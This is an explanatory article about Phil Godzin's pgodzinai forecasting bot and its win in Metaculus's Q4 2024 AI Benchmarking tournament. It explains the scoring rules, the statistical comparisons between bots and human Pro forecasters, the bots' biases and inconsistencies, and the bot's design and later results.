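# Phil Godzin's pgodzinai bot and its first place in Metaculus's AI Benchmarking tournament of late 2024

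## How the tournaments worked and how forecasts were scored

Pgodzinai is a program that forecasts real events. Phil Godzin, a staff software engineer, built it around large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It came first in a forecasting tournament for bots that the website Metaculus held in the fourth quarter (Q4) of 2024.

On Metaculus, people assign probabilities to questions about the future, such as whether a politician will drop out of a race by a certain date, and Metaculus scores their forecasts once the answer is known. In 2024 it started a parallel series of four quarterly tournaments for software, each with $30,000 in prizes. Metaculus' *Q3 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2024) was the first and ran from July to October. pgodzinai came first in the second tournament, Q4, and won $9,658. Metaculus announced the Q4 winners in January 2025.

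In Q4, by Metaculus's count, 44 bots competed with one another for the prizes on 402 questions. Metaculus also paid ten Pro Forecasters (Pros), people with excellent forecasting records, to answer 122 of those questions. Comparing the bots with the Pros was the main reason for running the series, but the comparison did not affect the prizes.

### The rules

Before the first tournament began, Metaculus published rules for all four. Five to ten yes-or-no questions would appear each day and stay open for 24 hours. Only bots could forecast, with no human participation. A forecast counted only if the bot also posted a written rationale in the comments. Metaculus wanted the rationales as a record of how the bots reasoned and did not grade them. Bot makers also had to provide either their code or a description of the bot.

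While a question was open, the bots could not see the Community Prediction, the running median of everyone's forecasts that Metaculus normally displays. That median is more accurate than most of the individual forecasters who contribute to it, so a bot could have done well just by copying it. The Pros worked in a private project for the same reason.

Metaculus also used spot scoring, so only the forecast standing when a question closed to bots counted, and a bot could revise its forecast during the 24 hours without penalty. On the rest of the site, Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question.

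Almost all of this still held in Q4. Metaculus had hoped to add numeric questions that quarter, but Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, confirm that both 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. The winners' announcement, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, lists numeric and multiple-choice questions among the changes for early 2025, along with random opening times and windows as short as an hour or two. Metaculus meant the random timing to reinforce the ban on human help. In 2024 a bot's maker had a whole day in which they could check and change a forecast, so the ban presumably relied more on trust. Metaculus also kept copying questions from the Quarterly Cup, a contest for human forecasters. *Q4 2024 Quarterly Cup* (Metaculus, 2024), the contest's page, invites people to try to beat the bots on them.

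All the questions concerned events that had not happened yet, so the answers could not be in an LLM's training data. Researchers often test forecasting software on old questions because it is quicker, but the training data may contain the answers to those.

### Peer, Baseline and Head-to-head scores

Every score in the tournaments starts from the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a bot forecasts 80%, that probability is 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm drops without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes lower a score sharply. Moving from 99% to 99.9% barely raises the score if the event happens and lowers it a lot if it doesn't.

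The logarithm has another useful property, which statisticians call being "proper": a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating an honest belief. The Baseline score shows this most easily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula for a yes-or-no question as

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂(p) + 1)

where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0 whatever happens, and perfect certainty in the right answer scores 100. Now take a bot that honestly believes an event is 80% likely. If it says 80%, it gets +68 when the event happens and −132 when it does not, for an expected score of +28. If it exaggerates to 90%, the expected score falls to +21. At 99% it falls to −34.

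The Baseline score depends heavily on the questions. Even a perfect forecaster can expect only 0 on a true coin flip, while almost anyone can score close to 100 on a near-certainty. Comparing a bot's average Baseline scores from different quarters therefore requires some idea of how hard each set of questions was.

For ranking the bots Metaculus used the Peer score, which measures how much better or worse a forecast did than the other forecasts on the same question:

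Peer score = 100 × the average, over all the other bots, of [ln(p) − ln(pᵢ)]

Here p is again the probability the bot gave to the actual outcome, and pᵢ is the probability another bot gave to it. In an invented example, three bots forecast 80%, 50% and 20%, and the event happens.

| Forecast | Natural log of the forecast | Peer score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | +93 | +68 |
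| 50% | −0.69 | +22 | 0 |
| 20% | −1.61 | −115 | −132 |

The first bot's logarithm is 0.47 above the second's and 1.39 above the third's. The average of these gaps is 0.93, and multiplying by 100 gives a Peer score of +93. The three Peer scores sum to zero, as on any question, because each gap raises one bot's score and lowers another's by the same amount.

In the middle row, a bot that forecasts 50% earns 22 points even though it favors neither outcome, and it would earn the same 22 if the event did not happen. It gains points because a wrong forecast loses more on the logarithmic scale than a right one gains. A Peer score therefore depends partly on the other bots in the field. Overconfident bots are easy to beat, so a good Peer score against other bots does not by itself show that a bot would do well against skilled people.

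For the comparison with people Metaculus used the Head-to-head score, which is simply the Peer score in a contest of two:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p for the bot ÷ p for the Pros)

The bot's forecast is compared with the median of the Pros' forecasts. If the bot forecasts 80% and the Pro median is 50%, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or +47, if the event happens, and 100 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5), or −92, if it doesn't. An average of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative average means the Pros were more accurate. Metaculus counts only questions that both sides answered, so a bot that joined late isn't penalized for the ones it missed.

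### Question weights

Because Metaculus asked only yes-or-no questions, it had to split a numeric question about economic growth into several, such as whether growth would be above 2% and whether it would be above 4%. The answers to such questions tend to be correlated, so one bad error or lucky guess about growth may affect a bot's score several times.

The remedy, set out in Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, was to make related questions count for less. An independent question has a weight of 1. In a group of N logically related questions, each one has a weight of

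log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

For three questions, the weight is log₂(4) ÷ 4, or 0.5, so together they count as 1.5 independent questions. Two count as just over 1, six as 2.4, and a set of 64 (such as one for each team in a basketball championship) as about 6. The formula is a rule of thumb with no derivation. It would give a single question a weight of ½, so it only makes sense for groups. When Metaculus asked a question again later, the weight was ½ the second time, ⅓ the third time and so on. For questions that were only similar, the staff used their judgment.

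The question weights had a surprisingly large effect on some bots' ranks. On September 22, 2024, with the Q3 tournament still under way, Metaculus ranked the bots with and without weights. One of its own bots, mf-bot-1, ranked 13th without weights and 6th with them. It had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together counted as 1.5 questions after weighting. RyansAGI, a bot by a Metaculus employee, fell from 18th to 36th with weights, even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus attributed these changes to statistical noise. If a reasonable change in scoring can move a bot 18 places, its exact rank in the middle of the table doesn't mean much.

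Metaculus based the Q3 prizes on unweighted scores. For Q4, it planned to assign each question's weight at launch and use the weights in the leaderboard that decided the prizes.

### How scores became prizes

A bot's rank depended on the sum of its Peer scores, with a zero for every question it skipped. Its share of the prize pool was proportional to the square of that sum:

share of the pool = (bot's total)² ÷ (sum of the squared totals of all bots with a positive total)

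A bot with a negative total got nothing. Metaculus' current *Scores FAQ* has the same rule, with each Peer score multiplied by its question's weight before the scores are added.

Squaring makes the prizes much more unequal than the scores. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives the example of a $1,000 tournament with 30 questions. An excellent forecaster who earns 40 points on every question ends with 1,200 points and $762. An equally good one who joins halfway through ends with 600 points and $190, a quarter of the money for half the points. A decent forecaster who earns 10 points per question gets $48. Bot makers therefore had a financial reason to keep their bots running every day. The rule was still meant to spread the money more widely than the previous one, under which one person had sometimes won more than 90% of a pool.

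The prize rule has a small flaw. A bot likely to finish with a total near zero loses no money by falling further below zero, but it gains if a few extreme forecasts turn out right, so its maker has some reason to exaggerate. Metaculus acknowledges this and considers the sums involved tiny. It says honest forecasting is still effectively the best strategy for forecasters in the top quarter, provided the tournament has enough independent questions.

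### Telling skill from luck

A bot that averages −5 against the Pros might be less skilled than they are, or it might have been unlucky. To judge which, Metaculus used a weighted t-test, a standard method for testing whether an average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

The 95% confidence interval is based on the weighted average of the bot's scores and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions (here, the sum of their weights) gives the standard error, which is roughly how much the average would vary if the same forecaster faced a new set of similar questions. The interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. If the test's assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true average 95% of the time.

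In a hypothetical example, if a bot's average score against the Pros is −5, with a standard deviation of 50 over 100 weighted questions, the standard error is 5 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +5. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with a bot as good as the Pros, and equally compatible with one that is 10 points worse. With 400 questions and the same average, the interval would shrink to between −9.9 and −0.1, and the difference would be barely statistically significant. Metaculus had only around 100 weighted questions a quarter for comparing bots with Pros, so it could reliably detect only large gaps.

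The weights also widen the interval, because three related questions add only 1.5 to the count rather than 3.

The t-test assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Forecasting scores are fairly symmetric, but extreme values occur more often than in a bell curve. Metaculus therefore checked the results by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from a bot's own scores and measuring how much the average varies. The two methods broadly agreed for bots that had answered many questions but differed widely for those that had answered few. For a bot with only five weighted questions, the t-test gave an interval of −115 to +130, while bootstrapping gave −4 to +10, which is too precise an estimate of skill from so few questions. Metaculus kept the t-test because it was more cautious.

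### Choosing a bot team

Even a sound statistical test misleads when someone applies it dozens of times and reports the best result, which statisticians call the multiple-comparisons problem. Metaculus illustrates this with coins. A fair coin lands heads five times in a row only once in 32 tries, so five straight heads is decent evidence that a coin is biased. But if someone tosses 100 fair coins five times each, about three will come up all heads. If all 44 bots in Q4 had been exactly as good as the Pros, about one would still have looked significantly better at the 95% level by luck.

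On the September leaderboard in Q3, mf-bot-3, another of Metaculus's own bots, had the best Head-to-head score against the Pros but ranked 40th among the bots. This was partly because of one question, which asked whether the song "Rockstar" would win a music award. Mf-bot-3 gave it a 1% chance, the song won, and the bot's Peer score on the question was −383. The Pros had not answered that question, so it did not affect the bot's Head-to-head score.

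Before the Q3 results were in, Metaculus decided to make one main comparison per tournament. It would pick a "bot team" using only questions that the Pros had not answered, then test that team against the Pros on the questions that both had answered. Wilson and Bash liken the first stage to a qualification tournament.

In Q4 the qualifying round had 280 questions. Metaculus calculated each bot's average Peer score and 95% interval on them, and ranked the bots by the lower end of the interval. This favors bots with a long, steady record. Tombot61 averaged 6.8 points and Cassie only 3.6, but Cassie ranked higher because it had answered far more questions and its interval reached down to −1.2, against −1.8 for tombot61. (The original plan was to rank by a slightly different ratio, which would have swapped those two. Pgodzinai comes first either way.)

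Metaculus then built ten teams from the top ten bots, starting with the best bot alone and adding the next best each time. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. A group's median usually beats most of its members because individual errors tend to cancel out, but adding weak bots can make it less accurate. Nobody knew the best team size in advance, so Metaculus chose the one with the highest average Baseline score, again using only the 280 questions.

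*Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reports that this method produced a team of nine bots in Q3. In Q4 it selected pgodzinai alone, which scored 29.0. Pgodzinai and the runner-up together scored 28.4, and every larger team scored between 25.0 and 26.9. The gap between the top two scores could easily be chance, so with slightly different questions the Pros might have faced a team of two.

Luck could have helped pgodzinai on the 280 qualifying questions, but that luck would not have carried over to the 122 questions that the Pros also answered. Metaculus had picked somewhat harder and more uncertain questions for the Pros, so the best bot in qualifying might not be the best on those questions. Metaculus also published Head-to-head scores for each of the other bots, but advised readers not to put much weight on them.

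## The third-quarter tournament of 2024

Liptay counted 55 bots in the Q3 tournament, which had questions with a combined weight of 255. Many of the questions overlapped. When Metaculus tried out its weights in September, only about 40% of the questions counted in full, and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

### The bot team against the Pros

The ten best bots on the qualifying questions averaged more than 7 Peer points each. The nine-bot team that Metaculus chose from them had a Baseline score of 62, which means that it typically gave a probability of about 77% to the actual outcome. Metaculus later attributed this high score to the questions, which were less uncertain than the ones it chose for Q4.

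On the 113 weighted questions that the team and the Pros both forecast, the team's average Head-to-head score was −11.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −21.8 to −0.7. The Pros were significantly more accurate by the usual 5% standard. The p-value was 0.036, which means that if the two sides had been equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4 times in 100.

A score of −11.3 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros did, for example 71% where the Pros gave 80%. Liptay illustrates the score with a series of fair coin flips, for which a perfect forecaster says 50% every time. Someone who says either 28% or 72% at random would average about −11.3 against that forecaster. For events with a true probability of 10%, someone who says either 1.4% or 30% at random would score about the same.

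The 113 questions were barely enough to show a statistically significant gap. The width of the interval implies that the team's scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 57 points, five times the average gap.

The Pro median also beat all 34 bots that had answered more than half of the Pros' questions (by weight), and 31 of those differences were statistically significant. In September, when the comparison was based on at most 47 weighted questions, two bots had been ahead of the Pros. The 34 comparisons are not independent, since they all use the same Pro forecasts and largely the same questions, and any luck the Pros had would have helped them against every bot.

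Metaculus later found a mistake in how it had chosen the team. It says in its Q4 report that the best team had ten bots, not nine, and that this "does not materially change" the results. That is plausible, because a tenth forecast usually moves a median only slightly. But the upper end of the interval was 0.7 points below zero, so even a small change might have affected whether the result was significant. Metaculus gave no new score with the correction, and its report on the second quarter of 2025 still uses −11.3.

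### Who did well

MWG came second among the bots in Q3 and histerio third, according to Metaculus's announcement of the Q4 winners. Twsummerbot, a hobbyist's bot, came eighth, according to Wilson and Bash. Metaculus's written accounts don't make clear who won Q3 or whether pgodzinai took part.

One of the strongest entries came from Metaculus itself, which ran three template bots. Each searched for news with the AI search engine Perplexity and then gave an LLM a single prompt. The bots differed only in which model they used. Wilson and Bash print a 2025 version of the prompt, which they describe as very similar to the 2024 one. Its instructions are to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and then to give a probability.

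The template bot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o finished third according to Metaculus's Q4 report and fourth according to Wilson and Bash. Neither report explains the difference, which may come from question weights, since the leaderboard that decided the Q3 prizes was unweighted and Liptay's analysis used weights. The bot used only one prompt but finished above nearly all the entries that used several LLM agents or long chains of prompts, which surprised Metaculus.

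The template bot did much worse with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, than with newer models. The GPT-3.5 version came last of the 55 bots and did worse than it would have by forecasting 50% on every question. The version with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came 13th, but its average score was close enough to the GPT-4o version's that the difference could easily be chance.

A later test by an outside researcher also found little difference in accuracy between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, ran 12 LLMs on 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024, using a different news service. Lu measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better and a constant 50% forecast gets 0.25. GPT-4o scored 0.188 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.195, each with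 a standard error of about 0.012. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, did much better at 0.135, but Lu found that even the newer models were significantly less accurate than the expert forecasters.

Metaculus thought the template bots' biggest problem was bad information rather than bad reasoning. For example, the GPT-4o bot gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would stop being the Democratic candidate for US vice president by October 1. It misunderstood the question because the news it had retrieved didn't make clear that Walz was already the candidate. Metaculus estimated that these bots did very well more than 90% of the time but made terrible forecasts on a small share of questions. A wrong 99% forecast loses 564 Baseline points, and it takes almost six correct 99% forecasts to regain them.

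### Leaning towards Yes

Liptay also checked the bot team's calibration. He sorted its forecasts from lowest to highest, divided them into five groups and compared the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened. The team overestimated how likely events were. Events it gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time.

The team's five worst scores against the Pros fit this pattern. In each case the bots forecast a probability of 70% to 75%, the Pros forecast a much lower one, and the event did not happen. The team's five best scores came when the Pros were very confident (above 89% or below 11%) and wrong.

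The team had many small losses and a few large wins, which is what a lean towards Yes would produce. Suppose the bots forecast 29%, the Pros forecast 12%, and the true probability is 12%. The bots lose 21 points when the event doesn't happen, which is most of the time, and gain 88 when it does. On average they lose about 8 points per question, even though their best results look very good.

Liptay judged the Pros reasonably well calibrated and thought the bots' best scores were probably luck. The bots' big wins might instead mean that the Pros were overconfident. For the events the Pros considered most likely, their average forecast was 83%, and 72% of the events happened. But that gap amounts to only about three questions, and for the events they considered least likely, they forecast 2% and none happened.

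A bias towards Yes should be easy to correct. Liptay suggests lowering the forecasts, for example from 30% to 20%. But bot makers may have had trouble noticing the bias during the tournament, because Metaculus's public leaderboard included questions that had resolved early. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes at any time but normally can't resolve No until the deadline. Early results are therefore mostly Yes, which favors bots whose forecasts are too high. Metaculus left those questions out of its September analysis for this reason.

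The bot team was worse than the Pros at distinguishing questions that would resolve Yes from those that would resolve No. Its average forecast was 21 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 36 points higher for the Pros. Lowering every bot forecast by, say, 10 points would not have fixed this, because both of the team's averages would have fallen equally and the difference would still have been 21 points.

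Liptay takes the gap in discrimination as a sign that the bots had less knowledge than the Pros, which is probably right. But discrimination also depends on how far forecasts are from 50%, and the bots made far fewer forecasts below 20% than the Pros did. Moving each of the Pros' forecasts 40% of the way towards 50% would reduce their discrimination from 36 points to about 22, almost exactly the bots' figure, with no loss of knowledge. So some of the gap may reflect the bots' tendency to avoid extreme probabilities.

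### Forecasts that did not add up

The bots were also inconsistent, and Metaculus had noticed this in September even among the best of them. To measure it, Metaculus used sets of logically related questions. One set was about the total market value of all cryptocurrencies on September 29, 2024:

- Will it be more than $1.5 trillion?
- Will it be more than $2 trillion?
- Will it be more than $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion?

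A value above $1.5 trillion must be either above $2 trillion or between the two figures, so the probabilities for the second and third questions must add up to the probability for the first. On average, the bot team's forecasts for the second and third questions added up to 1.24 times its forecast for the first. If it gave the first question 60%, for example, the other two would total about 74%. The Pro median's forecasts added up to 1.02 times the first, or about 61% in the same example.

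Liptay describes this as a failure of scope sensitivity, meaning the bots did not properly account for how much each question covered. A forecaster with this problem might give a narrow range of values nearly the same probability as a much wider range that contains it.

Each Pro's forecasts were perfectly consistent. The extra 2% can arise because Metaculus took the median separately for each question. Suppose three consistent people give probabilities of 50%, 60% and 20% that the value is above $2 trillion, and 30%, 10% and 40% that it is in between. Their forecasts for the combined range are then 80%, 70% and 60%. The medians for the two parts, 50% and 30%, add up to 80%, but the median for the combined range is 70%. Taking medians might also explain some of the bot team's excess, but it can't be the main cause, because most of the individual bots were considerably less consistent than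 the team.

Metaculus also split up multiple-choice questions, which caused similar problems. The probabilities for a question's options should have added up to 100%, but according to Metaculus, the bots' totals in Q3 often exceeded 150%.

This kind of error loses points whatever happens. In a group of five yes/no questions where exactly one will resolve yes, a bot that gives each 30%, for a total of 150%, does better on that one than a bot that gives each 20%, but worse on the other four. Over the whole group it finishes 13 points behind, whichever question resolves yes. Metaculus's question weights reduce the loss to between 5 and 6 points, but it is certain on every such group, and a bot can avoid it without knowing anything about the subject.

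The same example shows how inconsistency can create a lean towards Yes. The first bot gives five outcomes a 30% chance each, and one happens, so its 30% forecasts come true 20% of the time. Liptay doesn't say how much of the bots' bias came from related questions, but such questions made up a large part of the tournament. Lowering all forecasts by a fixed rule would reduce the total for a group like this one, but it would also lower forecasts on unrelated questions that may have been fine.

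Lu's results may show the same weakness. Of the 12 models, 11 were less accurate on economics and finance than on politics. Lu suggests this may be because Metaculus often split economic questions into ranges, such as inflation below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%, and LLMs tend to be worse with numbers. Economics may also have been harder to forecast that summer.

An LLM that is given only one question at a time is unlikely to avoid these errors. It may find different news for each question in a group, and it has no record of its earlier probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model much newer than those of 2024. They trained a second, smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions together and revise the probabilities. This removed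 more than 80% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

Making the forecasts consistent helped less on its own. When Yuan and colleagues mathematically adjusted the forecasts until they fit together, the Brier score improved by only 2.8%, and when they had an LLM without special training reconcile them, the score got 4% worse. Probabilities can add up to 100% and still favor the wrong option. The team's own method also helped much less when they withheld the reasoning behind the forecasts, improving the score by 2.7%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from considering the evidence for related questions together.

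These experiments used a different forecaster and different questions, so they don't show how many points a Q3 bot could have gained this way. But Metaculus kept the yes-or-no format for Q4, and with it the groups of related questions. Because Peer scores depend on other bots' forecasts, a bot that forecast each group together, as Godzin's did, could gain points whenever a rival's probabilities within a group were inconsistent.

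## How pgodzinai worked and how far it finished ahead of other bots

Godzin tried to avoid the Q3 bots' inconsistencies by having his bot forecast related questions together, and he suspected this accounted for much of its success. He spent 15 to 40 hours on the bot, using commercially available LLMs and news services, and did not fine-tune any models (train them further for a particular task). The code was not public, so outsiders have only the description in the Q4 report, which Metaculus published with his permission.

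### From question to forecast

The bot first used an LLM to sort the questions into related groups. It then forecast each group as a batch so that the model could make the probabilities consistent with each other.

Some groups came from multiple-choice questions that Metaculus had split up, where the probabilities should add up to 100%. Others asked about a series of thresholds, such as whether President Biden would sign more than two, three or four executive orders. The probability can't increase as the threshold rises, so forecasts of 60%, 65% and 30% would contain an error, which a model can detect if it is given all three questions at once.

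The second step was to gather news. Many bots used either Perplexity or AskNews, a news search service, and Godzin's used both. His instructions for Perplexity ran to several paragraphs and varied with the type of question, since an election or a chess tournament called for different news from a market price or a disease. The bot also fetched as many recent and older articles as it could from AskNews. An LLM then summarized the relevant ones, and the summary went into the final prompt.

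Godzin gave that final prompt to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its main instructions were:

- Act as a superforecaster, the usual name for people with the very best forecasting records.
- Remember how the scoring works, and treat 0.5% as very different from 5%.
- Follow a list of forecasting principles.
- Bear in mind that your past forecasts have been overconfident.
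- Bear in mind that only 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes.

The scoring advice matters because LLMs can easily treat 0.5% and 5% as two ways of saying "very unlikely". A forecast of 0.5% scores 332 Baseline points less than a forecast of 5% if the event happens, and only 7 points more if it doesn't. The 35% figure was a simple correction for the bias towards Yes that had hurt the bots in Q3, and it turned out to be about right. Of the Q4 questions that the Pros also answered, roughly twice as many resolved No as Yes.

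The bot ran the prompt three times with GPT-4o and five times with Claude, dropped the two most extreme answers and averaged the other six. Suppose GPT-4o answers 22%, 30% and 35%, and Claude answers 15%, 18%, 20%, 25% and 70%. If "most extreme" means the lowest and the highest, the bot drops 15% and 70%, and its forecast is

(18 + 20 + 22 + 25 + 30 + 35) ÷ 6 = 25%

The average of all eight answers would have been 29%, because of the single 70%. The median would have been 23.5%.

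Dropping the extremes protects the forecast from one strange answer. It does little when most of the answers share a mistake, which could easily happen if all eight runs used the same faulty news summary.

Averaging also works better than taking a median for grouped questions. If each run's probabilities for a group add up to 100%, their averages do too, whereas medians may not. The bot may drop different runs' answers on different questions, so the averages may not add up to exactly 100%, but the total should stay close.

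Much of this was standard practice. Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots with positive Peer scores, and 13 replied. About three quarters of them called an LLM repeatedly and took an average or median, and the top five bots relied mainly on the same two models as Godzin. He also didn't put in unusually long hours. Four of the bots took less than 15 hours to build, while six took at least 80 hours, and two of those six took more than a month of full-time work. The grouping step looks like the most distinctive part of his design, although Metaculus does not say how many other bots had a similar step.

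### The margin

The table shows the leading competitors' average Peer scores on the 280 questions that only bots answered. The prize figures come from Metaculus's announcement of the winners, and the prizes depended on results from the whole tournament.

| Bot | Average Peer score | 95% interval | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| pgodzinai | 13.2 | 8.3 to 18.1 | $9,658 |
| MWG | 8.8 | 3.3 to 14.4 | $4,477 |
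| annabot | 7.9 | 4.7 to 11.1 | outside the top five |
| histerio | 7.9 | 3.5 to 12.2 | $3,312 |
| GreeneiBot2 | 7.6 | 3.3 to 11.8 | $3,930 |
| manticAI | 7.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | $3,410 |

An average score of 13.2 means pgodzinai typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 14% higher than the other bots did, for example 57% where they gave 50%. It led MWG by 4.4 points per question.

Pgodzinai won $9,658, almost a third of the $30,000 prize pool and more than twice MWG's $4,477. The prize rule exaggerates the difference because it squares each bot's total score. If Metaculus applied the rule as published, pgodzinai's total was about 1.47 times MWG's, the square root of the ratio between their prizes.

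Pgodzinai's lead was larger on the bot-only questions. Multiplying each bot's average by the combined weight of the questions it answered gives about 3,140 points for pgodzinai and 1,870 for MWG, a ratio of 1.67. Part of that lead came from MWG missing about a tenth of the questions by weight. If the ratio over the whole tournament was only 1.47, pgodzinai's lead must have been proportionally smaller on the questions that the Pros also answered.

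Metaculus also reported that the Community Prediction would have come second, behind pgodzinai. Only bots could forecast in the tournament, so the Community Prediction was presumably the running median of the bots' forecasts.

### Was pgodzinai significantly better than its rivals?

Metaculus suggested that it was. Among the bots that answered more than half of the questions, only MWG had an average inside pgodzinai's interval of 8.3 to 18.1. But this comparison treats the rivals' averages as exact, when they are just as uncertain as pgodzinai's. Annabot's interval reaches 11.1 and histerio's reaches 12.2. Eight of the other nine bots in the top ten have intervals that extend above 8.3.

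Metaculus also gives pgodzinai a p-value below 0.0000005, from a test of its average Peer score against zero, the average for the whole field. This is very strong evidence that pgodzinai was better than the average entrant. Multiplying the p-value by 44, a cautious way to allow for picking the best of 44 bots, still leaves it below about 1 in 45,000. But the next five bots were also significantly better than average, with p-values below 0.005, so the test doesn't show that pgodzinai was better than they were.

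Overlapping intervals don't prove that two bots are equally good. The intervals imply standard errors of about 2.5 points for pgodzinai and 2.8 for MWG. If the two bots' scores were unrelated, the 4.4-point gap between them would have a standard error of about 3.8. The gap would then be only 1.2 standard errors, and statistical significance requires about 2. The gap between pgodzinai and annabot would be 1.8 standard errors, which also falls short.

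The scores were probably related, though, because the bots answered mostly the same questions. The right method is a paired test, which subtracts one bot's score from the other's on each question and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. This cancels out any luck the two bots shared. By the same rough arithmetic, pgodzinai's lead over histerio would be significant if the correlation between their scores was above about 0.35, which seems quite possible. For MWG, it would need to be above about 0.65. Metaculus doesn't report a paired test of pgodzinai against any rival, so its suggestion may be right but is unproven.

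The selection of pgodzinai alone as the bot team is some evidence that its lead was real. Adding annabot, second in the qualifying ranking, lowered the team's Baseline score by 0.61 points. The median of two forecasts is their average, and under a logarithmic scoring rule that average always scores at least as well as the mean of the two forecasts' separate scores. If annabot had been as accurate as pgodzinai on those questions, adding it couldn't have lowered the score. But the drop was small, and it came from the same 280 questions as the Peer scores, so any luck that raised pgodzinai's average Peer score would have helped it here too.

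### Later tournaments

New questions are a better test of whether a bot was lucky. In the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus began asking multiple-choice and numeric questions directly. Godzin told Metaculus that his advantage might disappear because the new format forced the probabilities for a multiple-choice question to add up to 100%. Metaculus's report adds that "he may have just gotten extremely lucky". Godzin planned to add models from Google and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to the two he already used.

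Pgodzinai dropped out of the top three in the next quarter's tournament. Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) lists manticAI, acm_bot and GreeneiBot2 in those places. On the yes-or-no questions alone, however, pgodzinai came second, behind manticAI.

This only partly fits Godzin's explanation. Metaculus no longer needed to split multiple-choice and numeric questions into groups of yes-or-no questions, so if grouping had been his bot's main strength, it should have lost ground on yes-or-no questions too. But the bot still did best on those. The rest of its design was probably good as well, and its overall result suffered because it was weaker on the new question types, which Metaculus thought were difficult for competitors in general.

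pgodzinai recovered in the second quarter (Q2) of 2025, when it came second among the competitors and won $4,563, behind Panshul42 with $7,550, according to Metaculus's *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025). That quarter had 54 bot makers, and 42% of the questions were numeric or multiple-choice, so Godzin seems to have fixed much of the bot's weakness on those question types. In Metaculus's survey he still put his total time at no more than 40 hours.

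By spring 2026 the field was much larger. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) ranks pgodzinai seventh of 173 bots, with an average Peer score of 13.5 and a 95% interval of 9.4 to 17.6. GreeneiBot2, which had come third in Q4 2024, won with 18.9. Pgodzinai's average was almost the same as in 2024, but Peer scores depend on the other entrants, so this doesn't show whether the bot had improved.

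These results make it unlikely that the 2024 win was only luck. A mediocre bot might win one tournament, but it would rarely come second and seventh in later ones. But the results are better evidence of Godzin's skill as a bot maker than of the quality of his 2024 design, because he could change the bot between and during tournaments.

### Models and scaffolding

Pgodzinai's lead could have come from the LLMs it used or from the scaffolding, meaning the prompts, searches and calculations around them. Metaculus's template bots help to separate the two. In Q4 there were four, with the same prompt and AskNews as their source. Over all the questions, they had these average Peer scores:

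| Model | Average Peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6.6 | 1.0 to 12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 3.6 | −1.9 to 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | −3.6 to 6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | −9.9 | −17.6 to −2.2 |

The choice of model clearly mattered, since the two versions of Claude were 13.5 points apart, about as far as pgodzinai was from the average entrant. But Godzin didn't use the strongest of the four models, OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. On the bot-only questions, pgodzinai averaged 13.2 and the template bot with the version of Claude he used averaged 6.2. The 7-point gap is a rough estimate of what his scaffolding added, including the mixing of two models, but it is very uncertain because the template bot's interval ran from −0.4 to 12.7.

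Metaculus nevertheless concluded in its 2025 analyses that models matter more than prompts. In Q1 2025 the template bot with OpenAI's o1 came first of 45 bots. In Q2 the template bot with o3, a newer OpenAI model, came second of 96. The GPT-4o template bot came third or fourth in Q3 2024, then fell to 17th of 44 in Q4, 44th of 45 in Q1 2025 and 82nd of 96 in Q2, as competitors moved to better models.

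These rankings don't show how much good scaffolding would have added to o1 or o3. Most competitors avoided those models because of the cost, so the tournaments were mainly between simple bots that used expensive models and elaborate bots that used cheaper ones.

Comparisons between bots that used the same model are more informative. The best example in Q1 2025 was twsummerbot, which used GPT-4o and let the model call software tools. Wilson and Bash report that it averaged 5.5, against −5.5 for the GPT-4o template bot, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. Most other prize winners either were only slightly better than the matching template bot or were hard to compare because they combined several models.

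The results for Q2 2025 were similar. Panshul42, which used o3 alongside other models, had a total Peer score of 5,899, compared with 5,131 for the o3 template bot. That difference could easily be chance. TomL2bot, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 3,288, compared with 1,535 for the template bot with the same model. TomL2bot's maker, a former Metaculus employee who had written the template bots' original prompts, concentrated on the final prompt, reviewed the bot's output by hand and capped extreme forecasts.

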